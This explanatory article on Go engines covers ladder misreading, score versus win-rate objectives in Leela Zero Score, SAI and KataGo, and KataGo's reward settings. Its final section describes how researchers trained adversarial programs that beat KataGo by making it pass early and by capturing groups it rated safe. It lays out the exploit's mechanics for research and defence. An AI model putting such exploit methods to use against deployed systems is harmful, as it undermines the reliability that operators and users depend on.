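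To find the parts of the network responsible, the team used activation patching. They ran the network on the board without a breaker, but replaced some of its internal values with those from the board with a breaker. If the probability of continuing the ladder fell, the replaced values carried information about the breaker. They measured the effect as

effect = (log P after patching − log P without breaker) / (log P with breaker − log P without breaker)

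An effect of 0% means that the replacement changed nothing, and 100% means that it accounts for the whole difference. For example, if patching lowered the average from −0.925 to −2.15, the effect would be 50%.

Du and colleagues found that a small part of the network caused most of the difference. Of the 256 channels, or maps of the board, that the network passes from block to block, one mattered far more than the rest. It began carrying information about the breaker almost as early as the limited reach of the convolution layers allowed, so the network had learned to send this information across the board almost as directly as it could.

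The same channel mattered across ladders of different lengths and in different places, which makes it less likely that the large network had only memorised a few corner patterns. This finding does not contradict Tian and colleagues' explanation for ELF OpenGo, whose network had half as many blocks. The ladders in the study were also simple, and the average probabilities don't show how the network handles a breaker at the edge of the strip. Network 266 shows that an engine can recognise simple breakers and still neglect a ladder during search.

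### KataGo's inputs and the failure in December 2021

Wu went back to AlphaGo's approach and gave KataGo's network four maps about ladders. Three mark the stones that a ladder could capture in the current position and in the positions one and two turns earlier. The fourth marks the moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. A conventional search computes these maps from the rules, so KataGo still learns its strategy from self-play, without human games.

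Some forum users had doubted that this would make an engine stronger. In MikeKyle's thread, the user Tryss pointed out that the program would have to check every atari in the search, which takes time. Wu tested a version of KataGo without its game-specific inputs or two small rules for ending games sooner, and it needed about 1.55 times as much computation to reach the same strength. The ladder maps were only some of the features he removed, so the test doesn't show their separate effect.

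Wu also added layers that summarise the whole board and pass the summary to every point. These layers help with the limited reach of convolution, but an average or maximum over the board does not show which diagonal a stone is on, a problem the ladder maps address directly.

The maps have a drawback in the rare positions where a broken ladder is worth playing out, because an engine is less likely to explore a ladder already marked as failing. Such a chase can be worthwhile if the attacker's stones threaten another group at the far end. Lee Sedol once played out a broken ladder to his advantage, as chut recalled in *Deep learning and ladder blindness*.

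The inputs did not prevent every mistake. In *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, the forum user sunshower posted a position in December 2021 from a game between KataGo and Leela Zero. KataGo's highest-rated 40-block network at the time chose a losing move because it predicted that a later ladder would work. It still chose the move after more than 500,000 simulations. Sunshower had found the position about six months earlier and waited to see whether further training would fix the mistake.

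An older KataGo network had no trouble with the position, so sunshower asked whether training could introduce new blind spots. One position isn't enough to tell, but ELF OpenGo's changing error rate shows that a network can get worse at ladders while it trains. Wu replied in *KataGo Ladder Blindness* (2021) that the network had misread a deep tactic involving a ladder breaker. He called it "not exactly a blind spot, just some misreading", and said he would see whether the position could be useful in training.

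His answer suggests why the ladder maps were not enough. They show whether repeated atari will capture certain stones, but in this position KataGo also had to use its ordinary search and judgement to read a tactic that decided whether the ladder breaker would work.

The failure is weak evidence about KataGo's 2025 and 2026 networks, which are larger and have had years more training. They may handle this position correctly, and a test on many ladders would be needed to show how often they still make such mistakes. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still uses ELF OpenGo as its example of an engine that mishandles ladders. For KataGo, it cites attacks by programs that look for ways to beat it.

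### Whether leaving out ladder knowledge was a specification

DeepMind chose to leave ladder inputs out of AlphaGo Zero, and the Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo teams did the same. A forum user called dfan thought those two teams did so partly to confirm that DeepMind's method worked. All three teams could have supplied ladder outcomes as inputs, so one could argue that the misread ladders were a specification effect, meaning a consequence of what the designers asked for.

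But DeepMind's research goal was different from the objective it gave the engine. DeepMind wanted superhuman play without human knowledge, and it accepted slow progress on ladders to get it. AlphaGo Zero's objective was still to win, and leaving out ladder inputs made the engine's task harder without changing that objective. The objective does not reward a player for starting a broken ladder and losing the game. A perfect player without ladder inputs would never do so, because it could work out the result from the rules and the stones on the board.

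An engine that misreads a ladder can still win if it is far enough ahead, and the mistake then passes the perfect-player test, just as a slack move does. The engine's estimated chance of winning helps to tell the two apart. It barely changes after a slack move, but a sudden drop, as happened to ELF OpenGo in its games against professionals, means the engine had misjudged the position.

The removal test gives the same result. Network 195 needed a longer search, and the 40-block network recognised a breaker that smaller networks missed, but both still had a win/loss reward. KataGo is a weaker comparison because its objective also includes points, but the first AlphaGo received ladder inputs while playing only to win. Misread ladders are therefore a capability gap, and the designers' choice helps to explain why it lasted so long.

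The win/loss reward probably made ladders harder to learn because, as Facebook AI explains, ELF OpenGo learns whether it won a game but not which moves mattered most. KataGo trains on the final owner of each point, which should reduce this problem.

Moha suggested another influence, one closer to a specification effect. Leela Zero's volunteers tested each new network in a match against the current one, and the system stopped a match early if the first results strongly favoured one side. Wins by early ladders are typically quick, so moha thought this rule favoured networks that won that way. If so, the selection process rewarded fast wins, although the stated objective did not. Moha gave no figures for the size of this bias. It would explain only why Leela Zero's early networks favoured ladders, since they would still have avoided the broken ones if they had been able to read them.

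## Leela Zero Score: an engine trained on points alone

An obvious remedy for slack moves is to reward an engine for its final margin instead of winning. It would then gain from every extra point, whether it was ahead or behind. In theory, it would also win just as often. Any win has a higher margin than any loss, so a perfect player that maximizes its margin wins every game it can.

Developers nevertheless believed that training on the score would produce a weaker engine. In *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games*, Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues (2022) called this a "folklore belief" and tested it by training an engine, Leela Zero Score.

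### Where the belief came from

The first Monte Carlo Go programs played random games after each candidate move and chose the move with the best average score. From about 2006 the strongest programs counted wins instead. *SAI a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2018) cites research from 2006 and 2007 for the view that the score is a less robust reward. The paper also explains that using the score might fail in an engine like AlphaGo Zero because its search averages the values of many positions, so a small chance of winning by a huge margin could outweigh a high chance of winning by half a point.

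Much of the older evidence came from programs that relied on rollouts, in which obvious blunders are common. For example, Pachi became slightly weaker when Baudiš adjusted its komi by the average score of its simulations. A network trained by self-play might predict scores more accurately, so the old results did not show whether the score would work as a reward for newer engines.

### The training run

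Pasqualini's team trained a version of Leela Zero, called Leela Zero Score, on a 9 by 9 board to predict the final score, scaled to a fixed range, instead of the winner. Its search favoured moves that led to a higher predicted score.

Each training cycle produced 2,000 self-play games. A new network replaced the current one only if it won at least 55% of 400 games against it. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck about 3% of the time. The run met the team's stopping rule after 1.4 million games, or about 700 cycles.

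The team compared Leela Zero Score with networks from a 9 by 9 training run of SAI, the Leela Zero offshoot that learns from wins and losses. That run had levelled off after a similar number of games. The team played 207 matches of 20 games between the two sets of networks and converted the results into Elo ratings, a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss.

Leela Zero Score won 48% of its games against a SAI network rated about 3,000, and 15.5% against one rated about 3,500. By the Elo formula, these results imply a rating of roughly 3,000 to 3,200. Pasqualini and colleagues rate the strongest SAI network about 1,500 points higher, so Leela Zero Score would beat it less than once in 5,000 games.

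Most of this gap appeared within each engine's first 200,000 training games, and it then stayed roughly constant. The team enlarged Leela Zero Score's network at 900,000 games, but the engine became no stronger over the next 400,000.

A strong amateur, one of the paper's authors, played 15 games against Leela Zero Score and won 14. In balanced positions, the engine tried for extra points and lost games it could have won narrowly. It also seemed unable to give up points to improve its chances of winning. The amateur presumably knew how the team had trained the engine, so this description of its style is weaker evidence than the blind comparison of Leela Zero and SAI, but the engine's 14 losses are harder to dispute. Even the weak opponent in that comparison, an SAI network, ranked above strong amateurs.

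### How an average score can mislead

Suppose an engine playing Black on a 9 by 9 board, with a komi of 7.5, has to choose between a quiet move and an invasion. The quiet move almost always wins narrowly. The invasion usually fails, but when it works it captures a large group.

| Move | Possible results | Chance of winning | Average on the win/loss scale | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 98%: win by 1.5; 2%: lose by 2.5 | 98% | 0.96 | +1.42 |
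| Invasion | 20%: win by 41.5; 80%: lose by 6.5 | 20% | −0.60 | +3.10 |

An engine that maximizes its average margin invades and loses four games out of five. It would invade whenever the chance of success was above about 16.5%, whereas an engine that maximizes its win probability would invade only if the chance was above 98%.

The 20% measures the engine's own uncertainty, which can distort the average in two places. The first is the network. If it cannot distinguish positions where the invasion works from those where it fails, it learns to predict roughly their average result, a win by about three points, even where the invasion is sure to fail.

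The search can also make a losing move look like a winning one, because it averages point margins. Suppose it runs 100 simulations of a Black move that loses by half a point against correct play. White replies correctly in 95 of them, but overlooks a capture in the other five and loses by 41.5 points. Black's average margin is then +1.6 points. On the win/loss scale the same simulations average −0.90, because a win counts as only +1, however large the margin.

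A longer search reduces the problem under either reward. But an engine that plays only to win gambles on such mistakes mainly when it is losing, while one that plays for points can gamble on them even when it has a safe win.

Averaging causes part of the distortion in the search, but not every engine averages. *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (Cohen-Solal, 2020) uses a form of minimax during training. Minimax values a position by the best continuation for the player to move, so it would ignore the five lines in which the opponent blunders. But it would not correct a wrong network evaluation of the position at the end of the best line.

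### Uncertainty when ahead and when behind

In a revised version of their paper, published at a machine learning conference in 2022, Pasqualini's team analysed games that involve chance. They showed that a player who wants only to win should treat uncertainty about the score differently when winning and when losing. A losing player should choose moves that make the score less predictable. Ice hockey teams do this when they are a goal down near the end and replace their goalkeeper with another attacker. They will probably concede another goal, but they are more likely to equalize.

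A simple model shows the effect. If the engine's final margin follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

win probability = Φ(μ / σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. An engine trained on points considers only μ, but the chance of winning also depends on σ.

| Situation | Expected margin (μ) | Spread (σ) | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
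| Ahead, ordinary move | +3 | 3 | 84% |
| Ahead, complicated move | +3 | 6 | 69% |
| Ahead, safe move that costs a point | +2 | 1.5 | 91% |
| Behind, ordinary move | −3 | 3 | 16% |
| Behind, complicated move | −3 | 6 | 31% |
| Behind, complicated move that costs a point | −4 | 6 | 25% |

An engine that maximizes its expected margin does not give up a point for safety when ahead or for complications when behind, although both trades raise its chance of winning. Training on points therefore removes the slack moves that gain nothing, but it also removes the sacrifices that help an engine win.

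Go has no dice, so the analysis applies only if an engine's uncertainty has the same effect as chance. Pasqualini's team proposed that it does when the engine can only approximate the value of a position. They checked this hypothesis in software similar to AlphaGo Zero with the help of a human expert. The hypothesis also explains the gap between theory and practice, because maximizing points is harmless for a perfect player and becomes harmful only when the engine is unsure of the score.

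### Whether the objective or the training was at fault

Averaging explains why an engine trained on points should be weaker, but not why the gap is as large as 1,500 Elo. Some of that gap may come from how the team trained the engine.

The result rests on a single run, which can be misleading. Morandin and colleagues report that the first SAI runs on a 7 by 7 board failed to match Leela Zero. The ninth run was the turning point, after the team simplified the rule for starting new training games from the middle of old ones. Someone who stopped after the first run could have concluded that SAI's approach made an engine weaker. Leela Zero Score might also have improved with settings chosen for its new target.

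The scale of the reward is one setting that could matter. Suppose the target is the margin divided by 81, the number of points on the board. Turning a half-point loss into a 1.5-point win then raises the value by 2/81, or about 0.025, compared with 2 on the win/loss scale. The search's exploration bonus does not shrink with the reward. If the team kept an exploration constant suited to wins and losses, the bonus could outweigh the difference between a narrow win and a narrow loss. Visits would then mostly follow the priors, and the network would learn little from the visit counts. A smaller constant might fix this without changing the objective.

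The rule for replacing networks could also have slowed progress. It counted wins, so it would have rejected a network that had learned to score more points without winning more games. This seems a smaller concern, since a network that scores more points against a similar opponent will usually also win more often.

Limited computing power is a less convincing explanation for the gap. The team trained on a small board with modest resources, but SAI reached a much higher level in a run of comparable length. Enlarging Leela Zero Score's network did not help, so its size was probably not the problem. However, SAI differed in more than its target. Its network learned from games with several values of komi, which may have made it better at judging positions. An ordinary Leela Zero network that differed from Leela Zero Score only in its target would have been a cleaner comparison.

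The ratings are somewhat uncertain. In the 7 by 7 experiments, Morandin's team found groups of three or more networks that beat one another in a circle, which no single scale of strength can represent. They thought this was mainly due to the tiny board, and the Leela Zero Score team reduced the risk by testing against many opponents. Unlike the 14 losses to an amateur, the estimate of one win in more than 5,000 games still depends on the Elo formula holding across a very large gap.

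Elo ratings also count only wins, but Leela Zero Score was trained to maximize points. An engine that always played the invasion in the example would win only a fifth of its games but outscore its opponents by an average of 3.1 points. Its rating would be poor even though it did well by its own objective, so its losses would be a specification effect. If a good opponent always refuted the invasion, the engine would lose points as well as games, and its overreaching would be a capability gap. The games against the amateur look more like a capability gap, because a narrow win is worth more than a loss under either objective. Average margins against opponents of different strengths would be a better test.

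The study is good evidence that changing the training target can make an otherwise similar engine play much worse, but it is much weaker evidence that no engine trained on points can play well. The problem could be worse on the full board, where larger groups allow larger swings in the score. A stronger network might reduce it by predicting the score more accurately.

### Limiting the weight of large margins

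A game's score gives more information than the winner alone, so an engine might learn faster from it. KataGo did learn faster by predicting scores and ownership, but this does not contradict the result for Leela Zero Score, because KataGo is still trained mainly to win.

Wu also designed KataGo's reward for a larger margin to rise steeply around a central score and then level off. A small chance of a huge win or a huge loss therefore has little effect on how the search values a move. This reduces the distortion that makes the invasion look attractive.

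*Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) removes the need to decide how many points a win is worth. Its version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's general successor to AlphaGo Zero, needs only a ranking of possible results from worst to best. A crude version of this idea changes the engine's choice in the invasion example. Suppose the results are ranked from 1 to 4: a loss by 6.5, a loss by 2.5, a win by 1.5 and a win by 41.5. The largest win is now only one step better than the narrow win. The quiet move averages 2.98 and the invasion 1.6, so the engine plays the quiet move.

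The modified program learned optimal play on a sample game in about the same time as AlphaZero. This suggests that an engine can learn to prefer larger wins without becoming weak, provided its reward does not let a rare, enormous margin outweigh a likely win. It does not show that Leela Zero Score could have worked, because the sample game is much easier than Go and the method did not use raw scores as its reward.

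## SAI and KataGo: engines that weigh points as well as winning

Leela Zero Score replaced winning with points as its objective and became much weaker. SAI and KataGo still aim mainly to win, but give points a limited influence. SAI's search looks for moves that would win the game under a different komi. KataGo's search adds a small, capped reward for points to its reward for winning.

### Learning a curve from wins and losses

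A Leela Zero network estimates one number for each position, the chance of winning with a komi of 7.5. SAI's network estimates two, α and β, which define a whole curve:

win probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (α + k + x)))

Here α is the predicted lead on the board for the player to move, and k is the komi from that player's side, +7.5 for White and −7.5 for Black. Their sum is the predicted margin. x is a number of imaginary bonus points, and β is the steepness, as before. The formula gives the ordinary chance of winning when x = 0, and the chance of winning by more than five points when x = −5.

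The network has to learn this curve from wins and losses alone. If a player wins 88% of games from some position, the lead could be two points with β = 1 or four points with β = 0.5, and results at a single komi fit both equally well. Morandin and colleagues solved this by branching. After a self-play game, the program picks a few of its positions at random and starts new games from them, with the komi changed to cancel the predicted lead. If Black seems to be 20 points ahead on the board, White receives a komi of about 20. The network then predicts an even game, so the result is evidence that 20 was too high or too low. In the 9 by 9 training runs, each position had a 2% chance of starting a branch, and branches made up a third of all games.

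Playing each game once and scoring the final board under many values of komi would take less computation. An earlier engine used this method to learn 41 win rates, one for each komi from −20 to +20. Morandin's team objected that β cannot be inferred from a single final score. The method also assumes that both players fought for every point, which engines that play only to win do not do. Their slack moves would be treated as good play in the training data.

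On the 7 by 7 board, SAI's predicted margins near the end of a game were typically within half a point of the true ones. Branching seems to have been necessary for this, since the team could not achieve it otherwise. On the 9 by 9 board, two separate training runs both gave 7 points as the fair komi, although they led to different preferred openings.

The steepness β also indicates how far to trust the predicted lead. One of the 7 by 7 test positions contained a seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other's stones without losing its own, and misreading it changes the score by many points. Thirteen strong SAI networks disagreed about the lead, with a standard deviation of 6 points, but their β was low, averaging 0.57. Leela Zero networks trained for the same board gave win rates spread almost evenly from 0 to 100%, with no sign that any of these estimates was unreliable.

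### How λ and μ make a game look closer

With x = 0, SAI is an ordinary win-probability engine. Two settings, λ and μ (0 ≤ μ ≤ λ ≤ 1), shift its evaluation to a steeper part of the curve.

Suppose SAI's chance of winning in the current position is *p*. The program moves *p* part of the way towards 50%:

p(λ) = λ × 0.5 + (1 − λ) × p

It then finds x(λ), the number of bonus points at which the current position's curve has that height, and does the same for μ to get x(μ). When SAI is ahead, both numbers are zero or negative, so they act as a penalty. For every position the search reaches, the program replaces the win probability with the average height of that position's own curve between x(μ) and x(λ). If λ and μ are equal, it uses the height at that single point.

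With λ = μ = 0, the evaluation doesn't change. With λ = 1 and μ = 0, the average covers every komi from the real one to the one that would make the game even. With λ = μ = 1, SAI uses only the even komi, so it always evaluates the current position as 50%.

The effect is large in a decided game. The table shows it for the earlier example of a mistake that cuts a lead from 15 points to 12, with β = 1.

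| λ | μ | Value with a lead of 15 | Value with a lead of 12 | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9999997 | 0.999994 | 0.000006 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.979 | 0.853 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.954 | 0.797 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.631 | 0.082 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.047 | 0.45 |

Any search can detect the drops in value in the last four rows. But the last setting, λ = μ = 1, has a serious drawback, because the search barely distinguishes a large mistake from a losing one. If the lead falls from 15 points to 5, SAI still wins, and if it falls to −1, SAI loses, yet both resulting positions have a value of practically zero. With λ = 1 and μ = 0, the values are 0.33 and 0.02, because the average still includes the real komi.

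The program calculates x(λ) and x(μ) at the current position and uses those values for the whole search. If it recalculated them at every position, a blunder in a simulated line would turn the penalty into a bonus and make the blunder look less harmful than it was.

When SAI is behind, the bonus is positive, and the engine overestimates its chances. This resembles dynamic komi, but without the rollouts.

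### Margins gained and games lost

Morandin and colleagues tested the settings on the 9 by 9 board with three strong networks. Each played against a copy of itself without the setting and against weaker networks. In the table, the weak opponent is the one from the blind comparison with Leela Zero, and the margins are averages over the games SAI won.

| λ, μ | White v. equal | Black v. equal | White v. weak | Black v. weak |
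|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 69.2%, by 8.9 | 30.0%, by 11.1 | 97.2%, by 7.5 | 97.2%, by 17.4 |
| 0.5, 0 | 61.8%, by 11.4 | 22.5%, by 10.2 | 96.8%, by 12.3 | 95.5%, by 24.3 |
| 1, 0 | 57.3%, by 13.6 | 11.5%, by 10.7 | 96.5%, by 16.6 | 89.7%, by 27.2 |
| 1, 0.5 | 50.8%, by 16.5 | Under 1% | 85.2%, by 28.9 | 70.2%, by 28.0 |
| 1, 1 | 43.8%, by 15.5 | Under 1% | 80.8%, by 31.2 | 60.2%, by 28.0 |

SAI could pursue points at little risk against the weak opponent, at least as White, but against an equal one it lost more games with each increase in λ or μ. As Black, it lost more games without winning by larger margins. With a komi of 7.5, half a point above SAI's estimate of fair komi, Black starts slightly behind. A setting that credits Black with the missing points makes SAI evaluate the position as if Black didn't have to win them. The team had expected this and warned of a "delusional" overestimate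 when SAI is losing.

They therefore tried switching the setting on only when SAI's estimated chance of winning was above a threshold. These are the results for λ = 1 and μ = 0 against an equal opponent.

| When the setting applies | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 69.2%, by 8.9 | 30.0%, by 11.1 |
| Always | 57.3%, by 13.6 | 11.5%, by 10.7 |
| Above 50% | 60.8%, by 18.8 | 29.3%, by 15.6 |
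| Above 70% | 64.3%, by 15.3 | 32.0%, by 14.5 |

Black's losses disappeared, so nearly all of them had come from overestimating its chances when behind. White still lost more games than when it played only to win, and Morandin and colleagues found the difference significant at both thresholds. White is usually ahead from the start, so the setting is active for much of the game, including while a mistake can still change the result.

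A gentler combination, λ = 0.5 above a 70% threshold, came closest to raising margins without lowering win rates. White's average margin rose from 8.9 points to about 16, and Black's from 11 to about 15. White's win rate fell to 66.2% and Black's to 27.5%, drops of two or three percentage points. Neither drop was statistically significant, but the setting may still have slightly reduced win rates.

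SAI had less room to pursue extra points against stronger opponents without risking the win. The team suggested choosing the setting according to the opponent's strength as well as the position, but in the experiments it varied only with the estimated chance of winning.

### Playing with a handicap

In May 2019, SAI played five games on the 9 by 9 board against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of professional strength. It used λ = μ = 0. SAI played the first four games as White, starting with a komi of 7.5 that fell by two points after each win. It won with 7.5, 5.5 and 3.5, and lost with 1.5. It then played Black with a komi of 13.5, also six points worse for SAI than usual, and won by 1.5 points.

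A network trained only at a komi of 7.5 would have misjudged who was ahead in most of these games. Training on many values of komi therefore helps even when the search maximizes only the chance of winning.

The λ setting matters more when the handicap is so large that the chance of winning is close to zero. In Morandin and colleagues' hardest tests, the weak network received two extra black stones on the board. That is an enormous advantage on 81 points, so White received some komi in return. With a komi of 6.5, two of the three strong networks won less than 5% of their games when they played only to win. Setting λ to 0.5 raised this to 12.0% for one and 22.5% for the other. (The conference version of the paper gives the komi as 8.5, but both versions describe a bonus of six points, which makes 6.5 when added to the usual half point.)

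The third network was already doing better in this situation and did not improve. With less extreme handicaps the effect was inconsistent, and λ = 1 never helped more than λ = 0.5. The team thought that an engine that overestimates its chances would play solidly until its opponent made a mistake. The improvement of two networks in one situation gives this only modest support. The team also thought that SAI should return to its true estimate once a mistake had reopened the game, which these tests did not cover.

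### KataGo's reward for points

SAI uses points to decide which part of its win-probability curve to look at. KataGo rewards them directly. Its search maximizes the average of

reward = (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) + c × f((x − x₀) / b)

where x is the final margin, b is the width of the board, and f(z) = (2/π) × arctan(z). The function f rises steeply near zero and levels off at +1 and −1, so points can never add or subtract more than the weight c. In Wu's main training run, c was 0.5 for the first two days and 0.4 after that.

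The search has to estimate this reward before the game ends. For each position, the network predicts the average and standard deviation of the final margin. The program models the margin as a bell curve with those values and looks up the average of f in a precomputed table.

The number x₀ is the centre of the curve. At the start of each search, KataGo sets it to the margin that its network predicts for the current position, so the reward is always steepest around the expected result. This matters in one-sided games. If KataGo leads by 40 points and c is 0.4, giving up three points lowers the reward by 0.040 when the curve is centred at 40, but by only 0.008 when it is centred at zero.

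A win is worth 2 more than a loss, so each percentage point of win probability is worth 0.02. The table compares this with the value of gains in the final margin on the full board, assuming there is no uncertainty in the search's score estimate.

| Points above the predicted margin | Reward with c = 0.5 | Reward with c = 0.4 | Equivalent winning chance with c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.7 percentage points |
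| 10 | 0.154 | 0.123 | 6.2 percentage points |
| 20 | 0.258 | 0.207 | 10.3 percentage points |
| 50 | 0.384 | 0.308 | 15.4 percentage points |
| 100 | 0.440 | 0.352 | 17.6 percentage points |

A ten-point gain is therefore worth about a sixteenth of the difference between winning and losing, a much larger concession than the 0.01% uPWarrior had proposed. By this formula, KataGo would choose a move with a 94% chance of winning over a certain win if the riskier move was sure to gain ten points. When the score is uncertain, averaging over the bell curve flattens f, so the points are worth less.

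The limit on f also gives the quiet move a higher reward than the invasion in the earlier 9 by 9 example. With c = 0.4 and the centre at the quiet move's average margin, KataGo's reward is about 0.96 for the quiet move and −0.68 for the invasion.

### Predicting points and wanting them

KataGo's network would learn to predict ownership and the score even if its search ignored points when choosing moves. For the score, it predicts the probability of each final margin. One part of the penalty for errors depends on the probability the network gave to the actual margin. Another depends on how far its predictions were from that margin, so being wrong by two points is penalized less than being wrong by thirty.

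The version Wu trained without these predictions reached 1,139 Elo after about two days, compared with 1,329 for the main run after the same amount of computation. By the Elo formula, the version with the predictions would win about three games out of four.

This difference is not evidence that rewarding points makes an engine stronger, because Wu did not train a version that kept the predictions and dropped only the reward. The difference may combine the effects of both, since a search cannot sensibly reward a score that its network has not learned to predict.

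SAI also distinguishes the lead in points from the chance of winning. Its network trains only on who won at various values of komi, never on the final score, and the predicted lead comes from the fitted curve.

A predicted score can mean either the average final margin or the number of points needed to make the game even. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu imagined a position where the two differ. One available move would lose by only about 4 points, but KataGo plays a complicated move that offers a slim chance of winning and usually loses by much more. As a result, it loses by an average of 20 points in games against itself, even though four extra points would make the game even.

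Wu decided to show users the number of points needed for an even game, which is closer to what a human means by being behind. But he kept the average result in KataGo's reward, because he worried that replacing it would interfere with the math of adding the reward's two parts.

His example also shows that KataGo can still gamble when it is behind. If the safe move is certain to lose by 4 points and the gamble loses by 16 more on average, the formula with c = 0.4 favours the gamble once its chance of winning exceeds roughly 10%. An engine that played only to win would gamble at any chance above zero.

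### KataGo's later settings

KataGo's example settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, shows how the reward had changed by May 2024. Winning still has a weight of 1.0. Points still have a total weight of 0.40, as in Wu's paper, but the file divides this into a "static" part of 0.10 and a "dynamic" part of 0.30. The program moves the centre of the dynamic part 20% of the way from the predicted margin towards zero, up to a limit. If KataGo predicts a 15-point lead, the centre is at about 12.

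This shift makes KataGo slightly more cautious when it is ahead. Its expected margin is then above the centre, where f levels off, so losing three points lowers the reward by more than gaining three would raise it. When KataGo is behind, the opposite is true, and the reward slightly favours risk.

The file has a separate setting for handicap games. With it, KataGo infers from the handicap or komi whether it is stronger or weaker than the other player, and adjusts its estimates to favour safer or more aggressive play. According to the file, this "greatly improves handicap strength". The adjustment is off by default in analysis, so users reviewing a game see unbiased estimates.

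Some settings could still lead to a few slack moves. When KataGo's chance of winning exceeds 95%, it cuts its search to 40% of the usual length, from the file's limit of 500 visits to 200, so that people do not have to wait. A shorter search is more likely to miss the move that gains the most points, even though that move would earn a higher reward. The file recommends turning this setting off for controlled matches.

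KataGo may also resign a game that it is losing by only a few points, unless the user sets a minimum deficit.

### How slack KataGo's play still looks

Egri-Nagy and the professional player Törmänen (2020) wrote in *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go* that engines with score estimates and variable komi fix the problem of slack moves. But they also described a "safe play mode", in which most engines start to give up points once their chance of winning reaches about 98%. They used this pattern to look for people secretly consulting an engine in online games.

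In one game against a professional, White made almost no mistakes until move 86, when White's chance of winning reached 98%. White then began to lose points by KataGo's estimate, while the chance of winning stayed at 99%. In another game, Black lost an average of only 0.16 points per move until move 61, and played less accurately after reaching a 98% chance of winning.

These games do not show that KataGo plays slack moves. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen measured the losses with KataGo, but they did not know which engine the suspected cheaters had consulted, or whether those players began choosing their own moves once they were winning. Leela Zero was still in common use at the time. The general description of "most" engines fits programs that choose moves by win rate alone better than it fits KataGo.

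Nobody appears to have published a measurement of slack in KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks. A good measurement would need positions whose best scores are known exactly. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) used endgame puzzles of this kind to compare KataGo with perfect play, but KataGo's networks have changed since then. In September 2026 its maintainers dropped support for versions before 1.18.0, and volunteers were training new networks based on the transformer, the design behind large language models.

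The clearest recent sign of lost points comes from very large boards. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, which lists networks for special purposes, says that a network made for such boards may not reliably maximize the score or fill the last neutral points when the board is nearly 40 lines wide or more. KataGo's reward favours those points, so the lapses come from errors in the network's predictions.

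### Why the slack moves happen

SAI's results help to show which of the points an engine gives up make its win safer. As White against the weak opponent, SAI gained about 9 points per win from λ = 1 with almost no drop in its win rate, so giving up those points had added very little safety. Raising μ to 0.5 added another 12 points per win but lowered the win rate by more than 11 percentage points. Giving up many of those 12 points had therefore made the win safer, at least for an engine that can misread a position.

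Giving up the first 9 points is therefore a result of how the objective is specified. Giving up the other 12 depends partly on the engine's limited ability, because a perfect player could pursue them without losing any game it should win.

An engine that is indifferent between winning moves can still choose the one that gains the most points. In one of the 7 by 7 test positions, White would win with any move, even a pass, but one move gained the most points. With λ = 0, Morandin and colleagues' networks chose that move more than 90% of the time, probably because the policy had learned from branched games in which altered komi made every point count. In three of the other four positions, the networks chose the best move more often as λ increased.

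This also explains why changing the search alone would not have fixed Leela Zero's odd play. Its networks were trained with only one komi, so they produced neither a curve to which λ could be applied nor a predicted score that the search could reward.

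## Attacks that beat KataGo: early passing and encircled groups

By 2022 KataGo was far stronger than any human and avoided much of the odd play seen in earlier engines. Wang, Gleave and colleagues nevertheless trained two programs that beat it in almost every game (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023, first posted in 2022). One got KataGo to pass too early and won on the count, and the other captured a huge group that KataGo had rated as safe. The first weakness looks like a problem with the rules and the second like a misjudgement.

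### Training an opponent against a frozen engine

Wang and colleagues call the attacking program the adversary. Its opponent was a fixed copy of KataGo, usually with the strongest network available at the time. The adversary could affect the game only by placing stones or passing, like any other player. It could run KataGo's network on any position and use the output, but it had no access to the network's weights.

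Unlike an engine trained by self-play, which learns from the moves of both sides, the adversary learned only from its own moves, because its purpose was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. During search, it sampled the opponent's replies from KataGo's policy network instead of its own. This models KataGo accurately when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it searches. The team also tried running a full KataGo search for every simulated reply, which was more accurate but took far more computation.

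The adversary began with random weights and would have lost almost every game to a strong network, so the team first trained it against an earlier, weaker KataGo network. They moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games.

A stronger player could beat KataGo without revealing a specific weakness, so the team looked for a circular result, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary players beat the adversary. Both adversaries fitted this pattern, losing even to amateurs. The team also tracked the computation used, because anyone could beat KataGo by training a copy of it for longer.

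### The passing attack

The passing adversary secures one corner and leaves some stones in the much larger area that KataGo controls. Human players would agree that these stones are dead. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends with the stones still on the board.

Under Tromp-Taylor rules, an empty point belongs to a player only if the empty area around it touches no stones of the other colour. A few stray stones can therefore stop a large territory from counting. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the komi of 6.5 that the team used.

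| Part of the board | Points | Owner by human agreement | Owner under Tromp-Taylor rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black's corner | 55 | Black | Black |
| White's stones | 50 | White | White |
| Black's stray stones | 15 | White | Black |
| Empty points around the stray stones | 241 | White | Nobody |
| Komi | 6.5 | White | White |
| **Result** | | White wins by 257.5 | Black wins by 13.5 |

The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, a version that Wang and colleagues rate at the level of a top-100 European player or a weak professional. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo's network.

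A little search helped KataGo considerably. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary won only 15% of games using its usual model of KataGo, although it won 88% using the more accurate one. Search can correct this mistake easily because two passes end the game. Once a simulation includes KataGo's pass and the adversary's pass in reply, the program scores the finished board as a loss.

### The dispute over the scoring rule

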